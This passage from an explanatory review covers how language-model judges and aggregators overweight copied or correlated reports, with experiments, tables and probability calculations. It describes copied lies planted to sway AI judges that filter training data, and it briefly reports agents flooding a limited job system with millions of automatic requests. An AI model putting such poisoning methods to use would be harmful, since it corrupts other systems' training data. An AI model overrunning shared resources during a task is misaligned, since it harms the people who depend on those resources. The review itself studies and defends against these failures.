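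Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims, although it had accepted 64% based on a single report, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. This may be partly because the judges could not answer "unsure". When they could, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the false claims based on one report and 59% based on three copies. With the note, it answered "unsure" every time, which is close to how it treated one report.

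In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly discounted copies without help. It accepted three identical reports from one outlet 61% of the time, about as often as a single report (64%). Repetition from one outlet did not sway Llama 3.2 either, but three different outlet names did. Neither model had evidence that the three outlets had worked independently.

The acceptance rates don't measure how confident the judges were. A judge whose belief in every claim rose from 0.49 to 0.51 would go from accepting none to accepting all, so a small change in belief could produce a large change in the table. All four models are also much less capable than the current best models, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and phi4, with 14 billion, were small even when released.

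Prior knowledge made the judges harder to persuade, whether a report was true or false. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, phi4's acceptance rose only from 7% without any report to 24% with three copies. When a well-known fact really had changed, phi4 accepted the change only 20% of the time after seeing three copies of a report.

Labels describing a report's source can also mislead a judge. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro three differently worded reports with a note that they were rewrites of one story, and its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If such a note were wrong, the model would discount real confirmation. Shao and colleagues cite a similar effect from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compared language-model aggregators with the correct posterior for reports from independent sensors. Statements about sources weakened the effect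 of documents that were not copies, but only by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. The largest of these reductions would lower a belief of 0.80 to 0.78.

### Repeated text and separate sources

A reprint adds another copy of the text and another outlet's name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effect of each separately in 13 open models. Each model had to choose between two tables that gave different answers about a fictional person, building or product. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media account, most models favoured the agency's answer.

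Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media answer more support in three ways:

- When one account's table appeared twice, the models' preferences shifted by 30 percentage points on average.
- When two accounts each had an identical table, the shift was 34 points.
- When one table carried the names of both accounts, the shift was only 6 points.

All 13 models switched to the social media answer in the first two cases but kept the government answer in the third, so nearly all the effect came from seeing the text twice. The models gave a repeated copy as much weight as a separate source, and gave a second source very little weight unless its text appeared separately.

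Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore mere repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as the original model did when no table was repeated. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources. All their tests used tables and multiple-choice questions, so they don't know whether the training would work on ordinary documents.

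The way software divides a document can have a similar effect. Retrieval systems often split long documents into passages before a model reads them. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words, in the same order, as either one record or four. When all the words came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The four models were small, but the way a developer splits documents may affect how much weight a model gives each one.

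Paraphrases of one document can change a model's answer more often than different documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, introduced GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions with about nine web paragraphs for each. On 200 of the questions, four models read paragraphs that contradicted their initial answer, either from different documents or paraphrased from a single one. The models changed their answers 63% to 68% of the time with different documents and 70% to 77% of the time with paraphrases.

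These figures probably overstate the preference for repetition. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the other paragraphs came from web pages. An automatic rating classed three quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence. The questions also had fewer than five distinct paragraphs per side on average, so the sets of paraphrases may have been larger. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first one or two paragraphs were more persuasive when they came from different documents, and paraphrases became more persuasive only as more paragraphs were added.

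Naphade also found that Llama-3.1-70B partly discounted copies when it first read one paragraph on each side of the question. Further paraphrases soon lost their effect, and distinct documents persuaded it more than paraphrases did. Smaller models did not do this consistently. Giving an aggregator a dissenting report along with the copies may therefore help, if one exists.

Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ross and colleagues that seems to contradict these results. Ross and colleagues found that duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved the accuracy of models' answers, while diverse documents improved it considerably. That would happen if the models ignored copies, but also if copies of correct reports only made the models more confident without changing their answers.

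### One report from each chain of copies

Because a note had so little effect on the two small judges, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies before the judge saw them. A program groups reports with similar wording into chains and passes on only the earliest report from each chain, so the judge doesn't need to understand where the reports came from.

The filter was first tested on a simulated month of news. A judge model decided which claims from the reports a small model could train on. Each copied lie arrived as one original and ten copies. The filter lowered the share of copied lies that the judge accepted from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 57% to 33% for phi4, from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by at most 4.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least, because removing copies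 makes no difference when the judge already accepts the first report.

The improvement was limited because the program missed some copies. It recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, so the chance that at least one of ten got past it was

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

A copy that isn't recognized as a copy looks like a second source. If such misses are independent of each other, a liar can improve the odds of getting at least one by sending more copies.

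The program failed to link any of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded, or the versions by two other models, to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures the share of names, dates, figures and quotations in a report that do not appear in an earlier one. A rewrite usually keeps these details, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones. If less than 40% of the details are new, the program treats the report as a copy.

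This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 was instructed to add invented details. It caught only 17% of pairs of real articles that shared a source, such as an agency story or a press release, because journalists usually add details of their own.

In the last experiment, Metales and colleagues inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both tests on them. The judges still read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim. The table gives the percentage of claims they accepted.

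| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| False, in reprinted articles | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, in reworded articles | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The result for reprinted articles is partly circular, because the same program had originally found those reprints. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. They were better than in the simulation, partly because the program could also link a copy through another copy it had already found. Its misses were also concentrated on a few articles, so most lies had no missed copy.

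With the filter, Llama 3.2 no longer accepted almost a third of the true claims it had previously accepted. It rarely accepts a claim based on a single report, so repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones. A developer who installs such a filter would need to check whether the judge still accepts well-founded claims that only one source has reported.

Colluding sources were two outlets that agreed on the same lie without copying each other's text. The filter had no copies of these lies to remove, so the judges accepted as many of them as before. For Llama 3.2, the filter made the overall result worse because it removed only copies of true claims, so the lies rose from 23% to 30% of accepted claims. Articles by two honest reporters who had interviewed the same liar would probably get past the filter too, if they differed enough.

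### Recognising a shared source and using it

Medical evidence needs a more precise rule than one report per source. The main paper on a clinical trial is often followed by others on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer-term results. These papers contain new information but all describe the same trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and keep what is useful from each.

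*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same. One case was the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The initial evidence was the main paper on a trial called STRIVE. The other two papers available were a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper on a separate trial, ARISE.

The models did two tasks in separate calls, with no memory of one task during the other. In the recognition task, they saw both further papers and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. In the judgement task, they saw the STRIVE paper with only one of the others, rated how well the evidence supported the claim, and marked whether the added paper was independent corroboration. Krishna and colleagues built 14 cases, some of which tested other skills, such as noticing that a trial had studied the wrong patients.

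Three of the original cases tested only whether the papers shared a trial. In each, GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all ten recognition calls, but when it judged the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls. Across nine cases, it correctly handled all 45 calls in which the added paper was an exact copy or no paper was added.

The other four models were small and open. Qwen3-4B also recognised the shared trial every time, but then treated the second paper as independent in both cases where it gave its judgements in a usable format. Ministral-3-8B did the same in one case. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in five of ten recognition calls, the score they would get by always choosing the first paper, so it is unclear whether they recognised the shared trial.

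A difference between the two prompts may explain part of GPT-5.5's result. The recognition prompt stated that a later analysis of the same trial is not independent, but the judgement prompt didn't define "independent corroboration", so GPT-5.5 may have taken it to include any separate publication. When Krishna and colleagues added the rule to the judgement prompt in one of the three cases, the error disappeared in all five calls.

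In two later cases, the models received trial identifiers and an instruction to group papers by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four calls in five to none, and it still credited an independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B made the error in all five calls of both cases, with or without the instruction. It had identified the shared trial in every recognition call and still made the error when given the instruction, so it is a clearer example than GPT-5.5 of a model that can recognise a shared source but doesn't use that knowledge.

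Llama 3.2 and phi4 had the same difficulty with the wire stories. The note identified the shared source for them, but their answers hardly changed. So even if a model can find duplicates, its developer still needs to check whether duplicates change its conclusions. Asking the model to explain its reasoning may not be enough. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had most influenced its answer, it was right for only 26% of questions.

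The evidence on medical papers is still limited. GPT-5.5 erred in all 15 calls, but those calls covered only three cases, and repeating a case shows only whether the answer is stable. Krishna and colleagues also counted yes-or-no marks, which don't show how much weight the model gave the second paper. A later analysis can justifiably make a claim somewhat more credible, so measuring whether a model gives it too much weight requires cases where the correct posterior is known.

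## Instructing a model to count each source once

If a model treats three reports from one source as three pieces of evidence, an obvious remedy is to tell it to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this instruction on artificial questions. A short program can calculate the correct posterior for these questions, but not for the medical claims.

### Two sources with three reports each

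Each question concerns a hidden state that is either 1 or 0. The prior probability that it is 1 is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Two sources each take one reading of the state, and a reading is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, and each report reverses the reading with probability e. All these errors are independent of each other. A report is correct if both steps go right or both go wrong:

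a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65

Shao and colleagues kept this figure at 65% and varied how much of the error came from the reading and how much from the reports. The three reports are copies if all the error comes from the reading, and as independent as reports from three separate sources if it all comes from the reports. They set the dependence, which is the correlation between two reports of the same source being correct, to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

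At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. Suppose one source's three reports all say 1. If the state is 1, the probability of this is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

The first term covers a correct reading that all three reports repeat, and the second covers a wrong reading that all three reverse. If the state is 0, the weights 0.749 and 0.251 swap and the probability is 0.135. The three reports therefore multiply the odds by 0.387/0.135 = 2.87. A single report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86^1.70 is about 2.87, so the effective number of reports is 1.70. Six reports can form only 64 patterns, and the program repeats this calculation for each.

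| Dependence | Worth of the second agreeing report | Worth of all three | Posterior from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

Counting a source once is therefore right only when the reports from it are fully dependent on each other. When the reports are independent, the source is just a label they share, like the name of a newspaper whose three reporters each interviewed a different witness.

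Dependence matters only when all three reports from a source agree. If two say 1 and one says 0, that pattern has probability e(1 − e) × 0.65 if the state is 1 and e(1 − e) × 0.35 if it is 0. The common factor cancels, so a split source counts as exactly one report. This holds at any dependence below 1, since sources never split at full dependence.

### The cost of the rule itself

The instruction told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and to ignore the other two. When the dependence is below 1, a program that follows this rule gives too little weight to sources whose reports agree. With an even prior, zero dependence and six reports that all say 1, the correct posterior is 0.976, but the rule gives 0.775. The program can also favour the less likely answer when a source's earliest report disagrees with its other two. With the same prior and dependence, if both sources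 split two to one in favour of 1 and both earliest reports say 0, the correct posterior is 0.775, but the rule gives 0.225.

Shao and colleagues scored each belief by its squared distance from the correct posterior. An average of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 0.04 to 20 points. The table gives the average for three rules, which a program can calculate without querying any model.

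| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion of all six reports | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| One majority vote per source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

A majority vote also counts each source once. At zero dependence, it loses less than half as much performance as using the earliest report does, because it treats split sources correctly. It beats naive fusion at every level of dependence except zero.

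These figures suggest when an aggregator that uses naive fusion should switch. Suppose some of its questions have full dependence, the rest have none, and it can't tell which is which. Using the earliest report would improve its beliefs on average only if more than 60% of the questions had full dependence. For the majority vote, the threshold would be 39%. Shao and colleagues did not instruct any model to take a majority vote, so it isn't clear that models would do so as reliably.

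A program that deleted reports with identical wording did even worse in one version of the test. Every report in that version used the same sentence, so the program merged reports from different sources, and its average at zero dependence was 0.0685. It deleted nothing when the sentences differed.

### Six models with and without the instruction

Shao and colleagues asked four commercial models 2,976 questions, 744 for each level of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned briefly before answering, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ran with their reasoning modes off. The prompt stated the prior, the dependence, a, and e, and it named the source of every report. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, answered the same questions under a slightly different prompt. The table shows how much the instruction reduced each model's squared distance from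 the correct posterior. A negative value means the distance grew.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.003 | +0.005 | +0.030 | +0.078 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.013 | +0.043 |

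Without the instruction, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the correct posterior on all but three questions between them. When told to count each source once, they followed that rule on every question and so reproduced its error. If they had been required to answer yes or no, the instruction would have lowered their accuracy at zero dependence by 7 percentage points.

Haiku overcounted at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones instead of 1. It followed the instruction on 94% of questions, and equally often at zero and full dependence. The instruction went from hurting to helping as dependence rose because Haiku's own answers got worse while the rule worked better.

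Luna had the opposite fault, giving the reports too little weight. It most often repeated the prior, on 53% of questions, and at zero dependence it gave three agreeing reports the weight of only 0.8 of a report. The instruction still improved Luna's answers at zero dependence, though its gains at the other three levels were too small to distinguish from chance. This improvement is surprising because the instruction was meant to prevent overcounting, and Luna hardly ever followed it. At zero dependence Luna's answer matched the rule's on 165 of 744 questions, and on 164 of those the rule's answer was the same as the prior. The instruction may have made Luna rely more on the reports, since it then repeated the prior on only 43% of questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because another prompt lowered the figure to 47% but brought almost no improvement at zero dependence.

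A developer who checks only whether a model obeys the instruction could therefore be misled. Among the four commercial models at zero dependence, the two that obeyed perfectly lost the most, and the one that obeyed least gained.

Some of the differences between models probably come from whether they could write out their working before answering. Haiku could. When Shao and colleagues later told it not to, its answers shrank from an average of 189 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15, and the number within 0.001 of the correct posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The prompt for Qwen and Gemma had forbidden written reasoning from the start. At full dependence, Qwen gave three agreeing reports the weight of 3.4 independent ones, and Gemma gave them the weight of 5.5.

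### Grouping the reports, or adding a general warning

A milder remedy is to keep all six reports in the prompt but group them under their source's name. Shao and colleagues had predicted that this would help more at full dependence than at zero. Averaged over the four commercial models, the difference in benefit was 0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031, so any such effect is very small. The average hides opposite changes at a dependence of 0.3, where grouping made Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better.

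Grouping had a much stronger effect on the open models. At full dependence, it reduced Qwen's squared distance from 0.097 to 0.062 but nearly doubled Gemma's, from 0.084 to 0.166. So a layout change that adds no information can harm one model more than counting each source once harms another.

Shao and colleagues also tried a warning without numbers. They told the model that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source add as much as the process behind them implies, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. The warning did almost no harm to any commercial model at any level of dependence, but it helped little. At full dependence it improved Haiku's score by 0.003, a tenth of the gain from the instruction to count each source once. The warning is probably the safer choice when a developer doesn't know how a model counts.

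Shao and colleagues replaced one of the six reports with a copy or paraphrase of another and identified the original in the prompt. Opus and Sol gave the copy and the paraphrase no extra weight, and they gave a new report from the same source exactly the weight it deserved. This result is more encouraging than those of the tests on reprinted news, but Opus and Sol had been told how the reports arose, and the judges of the wire stories had not.

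### When nobody states the dependence

The prompt presented each question as a probability problem with all the quantities given. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can weigh dependent evidence, but in practice an aggregator seldom has a figure, such as 0.3, for the correlation between two reports from one news agency, and it may not even be able to tell that they share a source.

Shao and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 998 of the questions. They withheld a, e and the dependence, and described the dependence only with a label from "low" to "very high". Opus and Sol now came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior on 319 and 435 questions, instead of all 998. A larger error was unavoidable, because the label doesn't determine the posterior. The average weights that they gave to three agreeing reports were still close to the correct ones:

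| Dependence | Correct weight | Opus | Sol | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 2.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 2.20 | 0.27 |

Haiku and Luna showed no clear response to the label. Shao and colleagues added this test after seeing their main results and call it exploratory. They also ran the two Claude models through a different service than before. When they sent 200 identical prompts through both services, Haiku's two answers were within 0.001 of each other for only 102 of the prompts.

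More seriously, this test did not include the instruction to count each source once. Nobody has yet measured whether the instruction helps a capable model that has to guess how dependent the reports are. It might do less harm in that case than in the main experiment, since the model would have no exact answer to give up. It could still lead the model to discard good evidence when a source's reports are only partly dependent.

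A developer can find out for a particular system without knowing the dependence, provided that some past questions have known answers. Write q for the model's belief, b for the correct posterior, and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On average,

(q − y)² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reasoner, and it is the same with and without the instruction. The difference between the two average scores therefore estimates how much closer the instruction brings the model to the correct posterior. Chance outcomes add noise, so this comparison takes more questions than the artificial test. Shao and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the model or the prompt changes, and their advice is supported by the fact that Haiku became less accurate after one sentence was added.

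Evidence from other tasks also suggests that no single instruction suits all models. Krishna and colleagues found that telling models to group medical papers by trial helped GPT-5.5 but had mixed effects on other models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu compared 13 models on conflicting reports in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026). They found that making the evidence independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1.

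### Removing the copies before the model reads them

Liu and colleagues compared instructing a model to count each source once with using a program that removes copies before they reach the model. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question, two texts supporting one answer and one text supporting the other. They then repeated the single text until there were four copies. This raised the share of responses giving the answer it supported by 9 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Four different texts supporting that answer raised the share by at most 16 points more than the four copies did, and in several cases the difference was almost zero.

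The researchers then labelled the copies and told the model to count each text once. The effect ranged from a reduction of 11 points to a further increase of 4, and the reduction was at least 5 points in only three of the eight combinations of model and question set. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so Opus or Sol would presumably do better.

If a program deletes the copies first, the prompt is identical to the one before the copying, so the copies can't influence the model. In a separate test with Phi-4-mini, eight repetitions of a wrong record lowered the share of correct answers by 27 points. Adding labels and an instruction lowered it by another 7 points. Deleting the repetitions restored all 27 points.

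Keeping only one passage per source would discard evidence, as using only the earliest report did. When Liu and colleagues gave a model four different passages from one document, merged into a single record, the model's belief in the answer they supported was 3 to 30 points higher than with one passage alone. They therefore recommend removing exact copies and merging each source's remaining passages into one record.

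How much weight a model gives to the merged record is less predictable. The effects of splitting and merging records described in the previous section were partly due to formatting, because four records have more headings than one. When the number of headings and the prompt length were held equal, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points. In another test, four texts based on the same advertising brief promoted a fictional product. Presenting them as four records instead of one made three models 10 to 27 points more favourable to the product, but made a fourth, Mistral-7B, 4 points less favourable. Merging a source's texts doesn't guarantee that a model will give them the weight of 1.70 reports, or even of one.

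Such a program also has to identify which records come from the same source. Exact matching and a standard test for near-duplicates failed to link any of the promotional texts, because each used a different style. Comparing embeddings linked them all and kept texts from independent sources apart. But Liu and colleagues had written the texts from fixed templates, and the similar program that Bara tested failed when the wording contained no clue to the source.

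## Different models that make the same mistakes

Removing copied reports does not make the remaining ones independent. Two agents that work from separate documents and never exchange messages can still reach the same wrong conclusion because their models learned the same falsehood in training or take the same shortcut. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) examined graduate-level science questions on which models from several companies had all given the same wrong answer. The models had applied a familiar convention where it didn't fit, such as stating a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

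Provenance can't reveal such an error, so somebody has to give the models questions with known answers and count how often they fail together.

### How often two models share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair, they calculated how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right, which would have inflated the figure.

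When two models both got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree one third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size and models built on the same base architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60.2% of their shared errors. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is

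60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7%

Larger and more accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike, even across companies and architectures. One likely reason is that good models avoid the easy mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong tend to have a tempting wrong option. Some of these questions may also have a wrong official answer, in which case good models would be marked wrong for agreeing on the correct one.

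Models from different companies can also have a hidden common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20, but gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20. The judge then marks 72 answers as correct instead of 60. A stronger model can score too low, because the judge rejects its right answers wherever the judge is wrong. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

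In the third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 résumés, each paired with a job description. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors don't account for all of the difference.

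### Shared misconceptions or hard questions

How much agreement is suspicious depends on how much we would expect independent models to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

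However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a misconception, the question is classified as hard and no correlation is left to explain. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked almost uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged only as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show which explanation is right.

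Models may agree on a wrong answer because they share a misconception or because the question is hard for all of them. Their agreement misleads an aggregator equally in both cases if it can't identify hard questions. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a model with different training data may not share the misconception but will probably still do poorly on a question that is hard for every model.

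In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found correlation between models' answers even where question difficulty couldn't explain it. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models tended to choose the same letter for the same string, with agreement as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance, given how often each model uses each letter, and 1 is perfect agreement. These questions have no right answer, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason that models agree.

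### Measurements on newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that decide which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged about 91% to 93% of 400 response pairs from the RewardBench test correctly. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three reports were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

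Choosing judges from different companies made no visible difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, estimated from the small models' answers, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed, going from 0.465 to 0.467. Ordinary difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though this adjustment would miss questions that are hard only for strong models.

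Errors in forecasts can be even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation arises because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, just as two trackers do when an aircraft turns unexpectedly. But human forecasters face unlikely events too, so this can't easily explain the whole gap.

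### When a majority of good models is wrong

Shared mistakes can make a vote less accurate than any of the voters. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each pair shares a misconception that affects ten of the questions.

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
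| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Each model is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. With independent errors it would have been right about 90% of the time. Any two of these models are wrong together on 10% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so the correlation between their errors is

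(0.10 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.375

This is lower than the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models. If all three models had instead been wrong on the same 20 questions, the correlation would have been 1, but the majority would have been right 80% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from a single correlation figure how well a vote will work. Hossain and colleagues similarly note that errors concentrated in a subgroup of judges can make the majority less reliable while lowering the average correlation.

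*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Agents that run on the same model

Agents that run on the same model can be even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on one model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a code branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents had to create something impressive, over half built either a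 ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

Agents can choose the same name without harm, but choosing the same plan may cause problems. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. These anecdotes about behaviour don't measure how often agents hold the same false belief. Anthropic expects more variety from agents with different histories and models, but still much less than from people.

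Making the answers more random doesn't help much. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each of five open models the same questions 25 times at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The higher setting changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

### Predicting the group instead of the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes to each question. The predictions closely followed the actual votes, while the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether they were right. So the models were better at predicting each other than at identifying the truth. If the models' answers are correlated, a model can predict the others well by assuming they will answer as it does, so this may not require special insight into other models.

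The finding matters because one voting rule tries to use such predictions to rescue a correct minority. Suppose 80% of a group wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of the group to say so. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%

Only 80% choose Philadelphia, so "no" is more popular than the group predicted, and the rule selects it. The rule works only if some members know the truth and anticipate the others' mistake.

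Groups of language models rarely met these conditions. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for experts, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. That test was built from questions that earlier models got wrong, so it is an unusually unfavorable case. On the other sets of questions, the opposite choice was about as accurate as guessing. Majority voting and weighting by confidence did not reliably beat a single answer either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning that a question needs a search or a human check.

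### Searching for counter-evidence

When all agents agree, their votes contain no sign of a mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied this using eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, to each of a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On the MedQA set, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

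Their test looks for evidence against the panel's answer. The model writes search queries that might support other answers, and a search program retrieves medical documents. All eight panel members then answer again, using the documents and an instruction to consider the opposing case. An answer counts as overturned if it no longer has a majority. On three sets of questions, the search overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

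The panel changed its answers mainly because of the counter-evidence in the documents. On MedQA, the instruction alone overturned none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1% of the wrong ones. With the counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, the panel abandoned 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones.

However, right answers were much more common, so those last two rates correspond to 12 of the 100 wrong answers and about 23 of the 646 right ones. About two thirds of the overturned answers had been right, so a system that automatically adopted the new answer would have become less accurate. It is better to refer overturned questions to a doctor, since being overturned raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 13% to about 34%. Surviving the test is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because 12% of the surviving answers were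 still wrong.

Wang and colleagues combined the test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other, and used both to decide when the system should decline to answer. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. How readily a panel abandons its answers also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned up to 54% of its wrong answers but also up to 28% of its right ones. All three models they tested were small, and none of the panels mixed models from different companies.

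### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

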